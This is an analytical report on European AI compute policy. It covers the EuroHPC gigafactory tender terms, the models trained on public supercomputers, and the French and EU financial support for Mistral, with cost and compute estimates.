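If national contributions exceed the EU's, the states reduce them to match, so a larger pledge does not automatically lead to a larger site. Any state that wants to pay more in return for extra computing time must follow State aid rules for the excess.

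### The deadlines and the bidders

EuroHPC originally wanted all bids by 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), updated on 5 November, moved the deadline to 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. Anyone who had already submitted a bid had to resubmit it through a new link.

EuroHPC granted the longer extension to give all member states time to finish their national budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Under the earlier guidance, a state with an unfinished budget could make a provisional promise but had to confirm it six weeks before bids closed. If that rule still applies, the extension moves the confirmation deadline for medium sites from 1 October to 24 December, by which time most parliaments have usually voted on the next year's budget. EuroHPC did not explain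 why large sites got no such extension. One plausible reason is that the states interested in hosting them had already secured the funding.

The deadline for bids for large sites passed on 3 December. EuroHPC had not named the bidders by 5 December, so only plans are public, and some of them may never have become bids.

France had at least two consortia. One, AION, wants to build a one-gigawatt site, according to Dosi's *Gigafactory IA in Europa* (2026). This would cost about $38 billion at Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt, so even the maximum public purchases of €2 billion would be a small part of its finances. In July, the other, ÆTHER, was in advanced talks about two campuses near Strasbourg, according to ServerNews' *Консорциум ÆTHER готов взяться за реиндустриализацию и ИИ-возрождение Европы* (2026). Clubic's *"Le match n'est pas plié" pour l'Europe* (2026) interviewed the head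 of Scaleway, a French cloud company, about its gigafactory plans.

French companies have also looked abroad. The computer maker Bull signed a memorandum of understanding with ČRA, a Czech telecoms operator, for a site in Czechia that would serve central and eastern Europe. Bull had already made a similar move in Finland, according to Boero (2026) in *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA*.

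Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three smaller companies (Verda, Nscale and Skeleton) teamed up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic gigafactory, as Stan (2026) reported on 16 November in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.

Banco Português de Fomento, a public development bank, is steering Portugal's bid, which centres on the deep-water port of Sines. EuroHPC allows public bodies to join consortia, so a government can help put together a bidder even if it cannot help choose the winner.

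Deutsche Telekom is the obvious German candidate. It would build in Bavaria, but in November it had not yet decided whether to invest. Bayerische Staatszeitung reported that the decision depended on workable financial terms.

### Does the public side guarantee only 10–15 percent?

Tim Höttges, Telekom's chief executive, said in November that the tender had disappointed the company. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Höttges had expected public buyers to guarantee 30 to 35 percent of a site's use. But this percentage applied only to the computing equipment, and Höttges put the real maximum at 10 to 15 percent. He also said that operators must reserve 60 percent of capacity for public bodies, which would leave many chips idle, and that Telekom's investors could not finance a site on those terms.

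The figure of 30 to 35 percent is about right, and it probably comes from the limits on public funding for equipment. The EU and the host country can each pay up to 17 percent of equipment costs, or 34 percent together. But the price of an hour of computing time also has to cover the building, electricity, staff, interest and profit, so the same money buys a much smaller share of the hours.

A rough calculation for a large site in Phase 1 gives a similar answer. At the minimum size, five years of continuous operation would supply

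40,000 chips × 43,800 hours ≈ 1.75 billion chip-hours.

The EU and the host country together pay up to €400 million. At €2 per chip-hour, roughly what renting an H100 cost in 2025, this buys 200 million chip-hours, or 11 percent of the total. At €1.50, it buys 15 percent. For a medium site of minimum size, the share is about 9 percent at €2. A consortium that builds a bigger site gets no extra EU money once it reaches the maximum, so the guaranteed share would be even lower.

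The 60 percent figure in the specifications describes how the public side divides the hours it buys at a large site, so the claim about 60 percent looks like a misreading. Sixty percent of those hours are for renting chips directly or using managed tools to develop and train models. The other 40 percent are for ready-made AI services, such as access to models already running on the site, aimed mainly at public administrations and small companies. For medium sites, the split is half and half.

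Neither the description of the lots nor the rules on contract volume require operators to keep 60 percent of the whole site free. Such a rule would also make little sense, because it would reserve four to six times as much capacity for public buyers as they paid for. Höttges may have been thinking of operators' obligation to try to provide a single large block of chips when a public buyer needs one for a heavy job, such as training a large model. Clearing that block could leave some chips idle for a while, but EuroHPC asks only for best efforts and leaves the timing to mutual agreement.

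Telekom also has a reason to complain loudly, since it would benefit from better terms. Its existing Munich site sold out without state money, so there is demand for AI computing in Germany. But even after its current expansion, that site will have only 20 megawatts, a sixth of the minimum for a finished medium gigafactory. Finding enough customers for the larger site is much harder, and with a guarantee covering only about a tenth of the capacity, the operator must find customers for the rest.

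The small public share also limits how much model training the scheme can support directly. At €2 an hour, the public hours at a large site in Phase 1 equal about 4,600 H100s running continuously, of which 60 percent, or about 2,700, would be for development and training. Mistral trained Large 4 on the equivalent of perhaps 9,500 H100s for two months. If EuroHPC and the host country gave all their training hours at one site to a single developer, that developer could do one or two runs of that size a year, with little left for the experiments that take up most of a leading developer's research compute.

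### Could American cloud companies become the main customers?

Customers have to rent the remaining 85 to 90 percent. Open Future argues that those large enough to make the sites profitable will probably include the American cloud companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The Commission's own analysis of the data-centre market gives this argument some support, as it found that operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because a contract with one of them brings a faster return on investment.

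EuroHPC explicitly allows bidders to sign up global cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", as anchor customers and lets those customers run their part of the site themselves. The services they sell from it need not meet the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site, such as keeping data under EU jurisdiction. EuroHPC reasons that large customers can help a site get started and become commercially viable, particularly in Phase 1, while European demand is still growing.

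The scoring may even encourage bidders to seek such customers. Financial feasibility is worth 40 percent of the first score, and bidders have to show that they can find business, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts. A long contract with Microsoft would be strong evidence of this, and would probably count for more than a dozen letters from European start-ups.

The scheme has several safeguards. An EU-controlled company must lead the consortium and have real authority over the site. The operator may not subcontract core technical work to companies outside the EU. It must also screen all users of the site, including those who come through an American cloud company. A public oversight body must approve access agreements with non-EU entities that raise concerns about Europe's security or strategic interests. Bidders that start with a few large customers must present a timetable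 for bringing in more European ones, and they should have European-controlled software running by the fourth year.

These safeguards govern who runs the site and who may use it, but they don't cap American customers' share of the hours. Public buyers take about a tenth, so a single cloud company could rent several times as much as the EU and the host country combined. Open Future is right that the rules permit the outcome it fears. Whether it happens will depend on contracts that the consortia have not published.

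An American anchor customer could help European developers, because the site might never get built without one. But if the cloud company rents most of the chips for years, a developer that later needs 20,000 at short notice may find that none are available. The priority for large training jobs applies to requests from public buyers, so a company that rents capacity commercially would have to negotiate its own priority.

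### Does a country have to give up its national developer?

The scheme's eligibility, funding and access rules do not require a country to close, merge or stop supporting an AI company, or to promise to use a common European model. EuroHPC buys computing time, and the operator that sells it gains no rights over the models that customers train.

A government can use the scheme to help its champion by giving the company some of its national hours, subject to subsidy rules. The champion can also rent capacity at the commercial price or join a consortium. If Mistral led a consortium, the public oversight body would have to approve major changes in the gigafactory's ownership or purpose, but it would have no such power over Mistral's other business.

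The rules restrict favouritism. A government cannot choose the winning consortium or limit its funding promise to a site run by its favourite company. It must pay its share even if a rival of that company wins. France, for example, could pay for computing hours at a site whose main customer competes with Mistral.

National budgets are another possible source of conflict, because money a government spends on gigafactories can't also support a national AI developer. France's planned contribution is small so far, at €100 million over five years, or about 3 percent of the €3 billion that Mistral raised in its latest funding round. Germany's €1 billion is a larger commitment and could have paid for substantial direct support to a German developer.

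## What models have EuroHPC's supercomputers produced so far?

The first gigafactories may not open until 2028, so the best evidence of what pooled compute does for AI developers comes from EuroHPC's existing supercomputers. Universities and companies have used them to train open models, most with a few billion to a few tens of billions of parameters. None of these models is near the frontier. Mistral, the only EU developer close to the frontier, tried one of the machines in 2023 but trained its models elsewhere.

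### The machines and the AI Factories

Four of EuroHPC's working machines matter most for AI. *BOOM* (Ciccone, 2025), a talk on training language models on public supercomputers, gives rounded chip counts for them. The last column of the table shows these counts in H100 equivalents, based on the chips' peak speeds at 16-bit precision.

| Machine | Location | AI chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
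| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 |
| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | 12,000 AMD MI250X | 4,600 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona, Spain | 4,480 Nvidia H100 | 4,500 |
| Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | 14,000 Nvidia A100 | 4,400 |

The total is about 37,500 H100 equivalents, nearly two-thirds of them in JUPITER. Ciccone put a single American cluster, xAI's Colossus, at 200,000 chips.

JUPITER is Europe's first exascale machine, meaning it can sustain 10^18 operations a second at the high precision scientific simulations need. It ranked fifth in the world in June 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*. France's Alice Recoque will be Europe's second, but it has not trained any models yet. EuroHPC JU counted Alice Recoque among twelve deployed machines in July, but its *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), from November,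 gives 2027 as the expected arrival date.

The first seven AI Factories came with a €1.5 billion investment, half of it from the EU, according to European Interest's *European institution selects seven consortia to establish AI factories in the EU*. Six more in late 2025 brought the total to nineteen in sixteen countries. EuroHPC JU now puts the investment at €2.6 billion. Thirteen smaller "antennas" serve countries such as Belgium, Ireland and Serbia.

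Much of the new hardware is still on order. EuroHPC awarded the French company Bull a €387.8 million contract for the Finnish AI Factory only in August 2026 (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). The models released so far therefore show what general scientific supercomputers can do for AI, and machines designed for AI may do better.

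### How a developer gets time

Access through EuroHPC's calls is free. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes three access modes that companies can choose from. A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

| Mode | Allocation | How EuroHPC decides |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small, for beginners | First come, first served, within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 chip-hours over at most 3 months | First come, first served, within 4 working days |
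| Large Scale | More than 50,000 chip-hours over at most a year | Evaluation after one of two cut-off dates a month |

The two smaller modes have short waiting times but also small allocations. A full Fast Lane award can run about 23 chips continuously for three months, which is enough to adapt an existing model to a company's needs but far too little to train a large one.

Researchers and public bodies apply through a separate AI for Science call or through EuroHPC's general calls, the largest of which is Extreme Scale Access. Applicants must generally be established in an EU member state or an associated country. For the older machines, the eligible countries include Israel, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Users must acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, help publicise the results and submit a final report, according to EuroHPC JU. These general conditions allow a company to keep its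 model private.

The rules also limit how much time companies can get in total. Slides from the ADR Association (2025), an industry body for AI, data and robotics, put the industrial track at no more than 30 percent of EuroHPC's share of each machine. The host country controls the rest of the machine. If EuroHPC's share of JUPITER is half, companies on this track could together use

24,000 chips × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3,600 chips.

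Mistral used 3,800 newer and faster chips to train Large 4 alone.

### EuroLLM

EuroLLM is the best-documented family of language models from these machines. Researchers in Lisbon, Paris and Edinburgh built it with several companies, including the translation firm Unbabel. The first large version, released in December 2024, had 9 billion parameters. According to *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025), the team trained it on 400 of MareNostrum 5's H100 chips, less than a tenth of the total. The training text came to about 4 trillion tokens in 35 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. English made up half of it at first and about a third later.

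*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a larger model with 22.6 billion parameters, which the team trained on the same number of chips and about as many tokens. It sorted web text into three tiers by educational quality and saved the best for the final stages. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took

6 × 22.6 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 5.4 × 10^23 operations,

or roughly 20 to 40 times less than the estimate for Mistral Large 4.

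EuroLLM-22B's chip-hours can be estimated from the training of a Swiss model. *Apertus* (2025) describes this open model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on a Swiss machine outside EuroHPC. The main run took 6.74 × 10^24 operations and about 6 million GH200 chip-hours, or 1.12 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour. The developers estimate that a realistic run, with overheads, would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which lowers the rate to about 0.76 × 10^18. At these rates, EuroLLM-22B would have needed 500,000 to 700,000 chip-hours, or seven to ten weeks on 400 chips.

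The team tested the model against others without letting any of them reason step by step before answering. The scores below are percentages, except for translation, which has its own quality scale.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Hard science (GPQA) | Coding (HumanEval) | Translation, EU languages (WMT24++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 50.8 | 26.8 | 53.9 | 83.9 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 41.9 | 21.4 | 44.5 | 76.0 |
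| Mistral 3.2 24B (France) | 67.4 | 47.5 | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B (US) | 66.6 | 47.6 | 73.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B (China) | 76.7 | 58.6 | 75.0 | 82.2 |

EuroLLM-22B translates about as well as Google's Gemma and better than Mistral's model of similar size. It also beats Apertus on all four tests with a third of the parameters. But EuroLLM's science score is close to the 25 percent that guessing would give on four-option questions, and Mistral's model is far ahead in knowledge and coding. Part of the gap may reflect the EuroLLM team's choice to publish its web data and code as well as the finished models, whereas Mistral published its model's weights but not the training data.

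EuroLLM also depends on foreign developers. The team used Qwen, a Chinese model family, to rewrite mathematics questions and grade the answers, and took other training examples from Google's and Meta's models. The project has 2 million chip-hours on JUPITER for its next stage, which will add speech, images and video, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. That allocation is about three or four times what the 22-billion-parameter model probably needed.

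### EuroLingua-GPT and OpenEuroLLM

Other language projects have received much more time. OpenGPT-X, a German research project, and AI Sweden won 8.8 million H100 hours on MareNostrum 5 for EuroLingua-GPT, according to idw, a German science news service. This was about 22 percent of the yearly capacity of the machine's AI chips, and at least twelve times the estimate for EuroLLM-22B. The partners planned an extensive study of how data quality affects multilingual models, so they did not intend to spend all the time on one large model.

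OpenGPT-X's best-known model, Teuken, has only seven billion parameters. The project trained it mainly on JUWELS, an older German machine outside EuroHPC, so Teuken is poor evidence of what EuroHPC achieves.

OpenEuroLLM, the consortium for open European models, has the largest computing award stated in a clear unit. In December 2025, it announced more than 10 million chip-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). It was the first AI project to receive "strategic access" to several centres at once. The consortium tests designs on small models before it trains larger ones. A year after the announcement, OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* presents a 9-billion-parameter model called Prelude and a training run for a 32-billion-parameter model.

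OpenEuroLLM's most useful product so far may be its data. Many European languages have too little good text online to train a model well, so the consortium's *MultiSynt* project received 3 million chip-hours on Leonardo to generate more. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents one result, a trillion-token collection of text translated across 36 languages. Germany's Soofi project helped fund the work. Companies have little reason to pay for such a collection and then give it away, so producing one is a good use of public machines, although it helps Europe's competitors as much as its own developers.

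Two Italian projects may have received even more computing time, depending on whether their allocations are in node hours or chip-hours. EuroHPC JU's *Minerva v. 2* lists 7 million "node hours" on Leonardo for a new version of an Italian language model, which would be 28 million chip-hours because each node holds four chips. EuroHPC JU's *Velvet* lists 4 million node hours over three months for another Italian model family. That would take up half of Leonardo, so EuroHPC probably meant chip-hours in both cases.

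### The competition winners

The EU has also awarded computing time as a prize. Its Large AI Grand Challenge picked four start-ups from 94 proposals in June 2024. The winners shared €1 million and 8 million chip-hours on LUMI and Leonardo, according to LUMI. The Next Web (2024) puts the total at 8.8 million hours, which may include time for a fifth company, Multiverse Computing. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* says each winner had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. The winners also had to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research.

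An equal share of 2 million hours would be enough to train a model of that size on roughly 3 to 5 trillion tokens, about as many as EuroLLM-22B was trained on. Most of the winners had specialised goals. Textgain, a Belgian company, works on hate speech detection, and another winner focuses on Baltic and Slavic languages. The French winner, Lingua Custodia, now called Dragon LLM, used Leonardo and JUPITER to develop a new model architecture. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* says the design handles long texts well and needs less energy.

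A second competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, is much more ambitious. Its organisers wanted a model that could outperform the best in the world, according to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). The model had to have at least 400 billion parameters and open weights. The lead applicant had to be an EU-controlled private company that had already developed a model with more than 100 billion parameters.

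The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced in June that EUROPA had won. The prize is up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. If that means 2.5 percent of the four machines in the table, it equals about 940 H100s running all year, or 8.2 million chip-hours. Domyn, the Italian company that leads EUROPA, had already built models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters before the announcement, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

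That much computing power is enough to meet the size requirement. At the Apertus rates, EUROPA could perform 6 to 9 × 10^24 operations. A mixture-of-experts model that used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time could then process 26 to 38 trillion tokens. Outperforming the best models would be harder, because Mistral probably used more computing power on Large 4, which still performed far worse than the leading models.

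### Did Mistral use EuroHPC?

Mistral used EuroHPC only briefly. In December 2023, EU officials presented the company as a participant in an early pilot. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TechCrunch that Mistral had run a few small experiments on Leonardo that summer, while the supercomputer was still starting up, but had trained all its models on its own cluster. TechCrunch's *EU to expand support for AI startups to tap its supercomputers* also reports that Mensch found the collaboration good and some of the results interesting.

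Mistral's main supplier of computing power was CoreWeave, a US cloud company. In CoreWeave's customer story *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*, technology chief Timothée Lacroix says that Mistral trained its models entirely on CoreWeave's machines, and that doing without that kind of infrastructure would have delayed it by at least a few months. The story is an advertisement, so it is not neutral evidence, and Mensch's "own" cluster may have been one that Mistral rented for its exclusive use. In both accounts, EuroHPC played almost no part in Mistral's rise.

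Mistral AI says it has since installed its own chips, beginning in July 2025, and plans a gigawatt of capacity by 2030. It is now even less likely to need free hours on public supercomputers, unless EuroHPC offers far larger blocks.

Supercomputers were also hard for AI companies to use in 2023. EU officials told TechCrunch that AI developers knew how to pack many chips into one box, but needed help spreading a training run across a supercomputer's many boxes. Sifted's *EU will allow European AI startups to use supercomputers* reported that Silo AI, a Finnish company, found training on LUMI extremely expensive because the machine lacks Nvidia chips. The AI Factories' support staff should make it easier to spread training runs across boxes, and JUPITER avoids LUMI's problem because it has Nvidia chips.

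### How does the largest award compare with a frontier model?

If OpenEuroLLM used every hour of its award on chips like those in JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, the Apertus rates would give

10 million chip-hours × (0.76 to 1.12) × 10^18 ≈ 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

Leonardo's chips are about a third as fast, so the total would be much lower if most of the hours were used there. The table compares both cases with other models and awards.

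| Training run or award | Operations (× 10^25) |
|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 0.05 |
| OpenEuroLLM's award, all on Leonardo | 0.2–0.4 |
| OpenEuroLLM's award, all on H100-class chips | 0.8–1.1 |
| EUROPA's prize | 0.6–0.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1–2 |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | more than 10 |

The award provides at most about a ninth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, which was ten months old when OpenEuroLLM received its hours. It would match a low estimate for Large 4 only if the consortium ran no experiments, and experiments are one of the award's main purposes.

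At the Apertus rates, the whole of JUPITER could complete a run the size of Large 4's in two to seven weeks and reach 10^26 operations in five to seven and a half months. But EuroHPC and Germany would have to turn away the climate scientists, medical researchers and other AI projects that share the machine. The main reason Europe's public machines have not produced a frontier model is that many users share them, and a larger machine under the same rules would have the same problem.

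### Mostly research and smaller models

EuroHPC has not created a frontier developer, and it gave little help to the one company that came close. Its clearest success is enabling research that would otherwise lack money. Renting the chips to train EuroLLM-22B would have cost about €1 million to €1.4 million at €2 per chip-hour, a large sum for a university group. At that rate, OpenEuroLLM's whole award would cost about €20 million, less than one percent of Mistral's latest funding round. Free computing time on this scale adds little for a company that can raise billions, and a company without that money still couldn't pay for everything else a frontier model needs.

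Smaller awards also tend to go to specialised work. In 2026, EuroHPC gave computing time to a company and university researchers who are improving an open model for Basque, according to EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque*. EuroHPC JU also describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learns from larger open ones (*EuroDistil-Compact*) and a start-up that builds medical-imaging models on Leonardo (*A EuroHPC Success Story*). These projects could be useful to their users even if none produces a frontier developer.

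It is harder to judge whether the money was well spent. EuroHPC's project pages list the hours awarded, which may exceed the hours used. There seems to be no public audit that compares either figure with the models released, or that shows what share of the industrial time start-ups use. EuroHPC chooses which projects to feature in its success stories, so they cannot replace an audit.

EUROPA could still change this record, since it is the first project to receive EuroHPC time with the stated aim of reaching the frontier. But the entry rules favoured a company that could already build very large models, so a good result would show that shared machines can help an existing developer catch up. Domyn would also need a new source of computing power when its year of access ends, about when it would want to start its next model.

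## How does France back Mistral?

France gives Mistral strong political support but, judging by the published figures, fairly little public money. The French state is a small shareholder and a useful customer. Most of Mistral's capital has come from a Dutch chip-equipment maker, a South Korean electronics group, American funds and, since September 2026, a fund that the European Commission set up.

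### Shares held by the public investment bank

Bpifrance has invested in Mistral since the company's first funding round in June 2023. Electron Libre's *The BPI's Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* reports that the bank kept the size of its first two investments confidential. The French news site finds this worrying because Cédric O, a former secretary of state for digital affairs, helped finance the company and, according to Bloomberg, owns shares in it.

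Bpifrance's later investment, in Mistral's 2025 round, was at most about €400 million. Mistral raised €1.7 billion, of which the Dutch company ASML supplied €1.3 billion. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists Bpifrance among the seven other investors, who together supplied about €400 million. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, so the whole €400 million would have bought only 3.4 percent of the company, and an equal seventh about 0.5 percent.

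Bpifrance's budget also suggests that its stake in Mistral is modest. Arnaud Caudoux, its deputy chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry that the bank invested about €550 million directly in young, unprofitable technology companies in 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2026). That money had to cover all such companies in its portfolio, although the bank also has about €2.5 billion for more mature ones. Bpifrance also took part in Mistral's 2026 round, again without a published amount.

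### Public contracts

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, testified under oath to the same inquiry in May 2026. Speaking from memory, he estimated that public bodies provide 20 percent of Mistral's software revenue and French public bodies 10 percent (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Mistral was aiming for €1 billion of revenue by the end of the year. If the French share stays the same, French public orders would be worth at most €100 million a year. Mistral is spending ten times that on research and development in 2026.

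Mistral's French customers include the state's digital directorate, the employment agency France Travail and Caisse des Dépôts, a large state-owned financial institution. In *Mistral AI*, Szczepanski (2026) sees the partnership with Caisse des Dépôts, announced in May, as a sign of Mistral's business model, which is to compete on local deployment and control of data because it has less computing power than the leading AI companies.

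Mistral also supplies the armed forces ministry, though Mensch gave no figure for this work. He said Mistral advises the ministry on how reliable the tools are, and the ministry alone decides how to use them. Unlike some competitors, he said, Mistral claims no right to oversee the final use, because an elected government has a legitimacy that a company lacks.

Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that Mistral works on a larger scale inside Luxembourg's central administration than inside France's central ministries. He would like governments to concentrate their orders on European AI companies instead of spreading subsidies widely, because a long-term order helps a company borrow to build data centres.

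### Sites, electricity and private pledges

France is attractive for data centres because it has spare electricity, about nine gigawatts on average by Mensch's estimate, and about 70 percent of its power is nuclear. But the government cannot reserve the surplus for Mistral, since EU law requires neutral access to electricity. In practice, Mensch said, sites go to whoever can pay. Cheaper power would also help only a little. Electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running AI models, so a 20 percent discount would lower the total by 2 percent.

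The largest sums that people associate with French AI policy are private. At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in AI in France. The plans were for data centres and other projects, and most had nothing to do with Mistral.

The benefit to Mistral can be indirect, as with Campus IA, a planned site at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a local member of parliament, put the project at €35 billion or more and its power at 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX is a main backer, and Nvidia is a partner. Bpifrance has a seat on the board, but Mensch called Mistral's role very minor and its stake tiny. Part of the campus will house Mistral's servers, and another part will serve large cloud companies, which compete with Mistral for customers.

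The value of political support is harder to estimate. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes how Macron made the company a standard-bearer for French innovation at home and abroad. That probably creates opportunities for Mistral, but Macron leaves office in 2027, and his successor may not promote the company as keenly.

| Form of support | Whose money | Known amount |
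|---|---|---|
| Bpifrance's shares | Public | Under €400 million in the 2025 round; other rounds undisclosed |
| French public contracts | Public | At most about €100 million a year |
| France's gigafactory pledge | Public | €100 million, with none reserved for Mistral |
| Sites and electricity | Mostly private | No published subsidy to Mistral |
| Presidential diplomacy | None | No figure |
| Pledges at the 2025 summit | Private | €109 billion for all of French AI |

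### From ASML to Samsung

Mistral's two latest funding rounds changed its ownership more than anything the French state did. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invested because it wanted AI for its products and research. ASML (2025) says that its €1.3 billion bought about 11 percent of Mistral, counting all shares Mistral might still issue. ASML also gained an advisory seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee.

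When ASML invested in Mistral, it had a French chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, and had recently hired Bruno Le Maire, a former French finance minister, as an adviser. In Free Malaysia Today's *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder* (2025), an analyst at the bank ING said that such connections help ASML choose its partners. He also said the deal made industrial sense because ASML could develop AI products more easily with a partner than alone.

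In September 2026, Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money. Samsung led the round, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity, an existing investor, as co-leads. New investors included BlackRock funds, the private equity firm Advent and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, which is also a major customer.

| Round | Money raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
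|---|---|---|---|
| First round, June 2023 | €105 million | – | – |
| Series C, September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML |
| Series D, September 2026 | €3 billion | Over €21 billion | Samsung, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG |

The law firm Orrick (2026), which has advised Mistral since its founding, gives the figure for the first round. Samsung's share of the latest round is less certain. In July, Reuters cited a report that Samsung might invest about €1 billion, which would buy just under 5 percent of the company. Like ASML, Samsung has a use for Mistral's AI. It plans to improve its chip manufacturing with it, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026).

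### European money for a French champion

The Commission set up the Scaleup Europe Fund so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026). The fund of roughly €5 billion combines EU money with money from private and institutional investors. The Commission's early partners included the Danish investment company Novo Holdings and APG, which manages Dutch pensions.

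EQT, a Swedish investment firm, won the job of managing the fund in May 2026. A commercial manager normally chooses which companies to invest in and negotiates terms, within limits the fund's investors set in advance. If the fund works this way, neither the Commission nor France picked Mistral directly. Kirk Lepke, a partner at EQT, praised Mistral for building models, infrastructure and applications from Europe, which he called the harder path.

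Neither the fund nor Mistral disclosed the size of the fund's investment when they announced the round. If the fund invested a tenth of its capital, that would be €500 million, or about 2.4 percent of Mistral, and five times what France has pledged for computing time at gigafactories over five years. Mistral can spend an investment on researchers, chips or experiments, but it can use a grant of computing time only for computing.

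The Scaleup Europe Fund is a form of European pooling, and one of its first large investments went to Mistral, the company that France promotes. This makes it hard to treat pooling and national champions as opposites. But the fund buys shares in companies that have already grown large, so it does more to help Mistral keep competing than to help a second European developer start.

### Mistral's own computing sites

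Mistral is also becoming a data-centre company. Mealha (2026) reports in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* that Mistral is spending €4 billion on data centres across Europe. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral already owned the largest AI computing cluster in France and was training its new generation of models there. He eventually wants Mistral to rely entirely on capacity it builds itself.

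| Site or target | Power | Status | Known financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Paris | Probably about 40 MW | Running | $830 million loan from seven banks |
| Sweden | 25 MW | Under construction | €1.2 billion investment |
| Another French site | 80 MW | Planned for 2027 | Not published |
| All sites, end of 2027 | 200 MW | Target | – |
| All sites, 2029 | 1,000 MW | Target | – |

European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres* is the source for the Swedish budget and the 200-megawatt target. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, is American. Mistral usually rents the building and its cooling from a specialist developer, then buys and connects the servers.

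Mensch puts the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion over five years, or about €43 million per megawatt. The Swedish site, at €48 million per megawatt, is close to that estimate. At Mensch's price, the €4 billion that Mistral is already spending would pay for about 93 megawatts, less than half of the 2027 target. A full gigawatt would cost about €43 billion, about fourteen times the latest funding round. Mistral therefore needs loans, and banks lend more readily to a company whose customers have already signed contracts.

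Mistral also expects the sites to help pay for its research. Mensch estimates that a gigawatt costs about $10 billion a year and brings in $20 billion from customers who run AI models on it. If the same ratio holds at a smaller scale, 200 megawatts would bring in $4 billion a year and leave $2 billion after direct costs, which is more than Mistral's research budget for 2026. However, a chip cannot serve a customer and train a model at the same time, so Mistral has to choose between earning immediate income and training a better model.

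This trade-off caused some alarm in August, when Mistral said its new capacity would mainly serve customers. It also began selling access to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, which hurt its reputation as a sovereign alternative. Mensch told the Financial Times that customers should have a choice and that Mistral could still protect their data. He also said the new funding would give Mistral about as much computing power as the Chinese labs. In October, Mistral released Large 4, which still scored below the newer GLM-5.3.

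### Microsoft as the anchor customer

In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing infrastructure and to distribute its models more widely. Microsoft already held shares in Mistral but did not buy more in the September funding round, according to Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

The agreement does for Mistral what the EU hopes its own purchases will do for gigafactories. "Billions" means that Mistral has secured at least $2 billion (€1.7 billion) from one American customer. That is close to the €2 billion maximum that the EU and national governments would together pay for computing time in the first phase of all seven gigafactories.

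The deal is awkward for a company that warns against American dominance. Two months earlier, Mensch had told the inquiry that American companies would soon buy up France's spare electricity, leaving little for European ones. A site that Mistral owns and rents to Microsoft is better in this respect than one Microsoft owns, because the profit can pay for European research. But Mistral can't use capacity that Microsoft has reserved for years, even if it needs the chips for its next model.

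### Does Mistral need the EU's computing time?

Mistral needs EU computing time much less than a start-up does because the amount available is small compared with its own capacity. At €2 per chip-hour, the first-phase purchases at all seven gigafactories would pay for about 23,000 H100 chips running for five years. Mistral's Swedish site, one of its smaller ones, has room for about 12,500 current chips at two kilowatts per chip, equivalent to some 31,000 H100s. Even if Mistral received all of this public computing time, it would gain less capacity than that one site can hold.

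Owning chips also lets researchers start an experiment the day they think of it, stop it when it fails and give the chips to another team. They don't have to apply for time, justify the project or wait for an operator to clear a large block of chips. But Mistral must repay its loans whether or not its chips are in use, while a start-up with an EU allocation risks very little.

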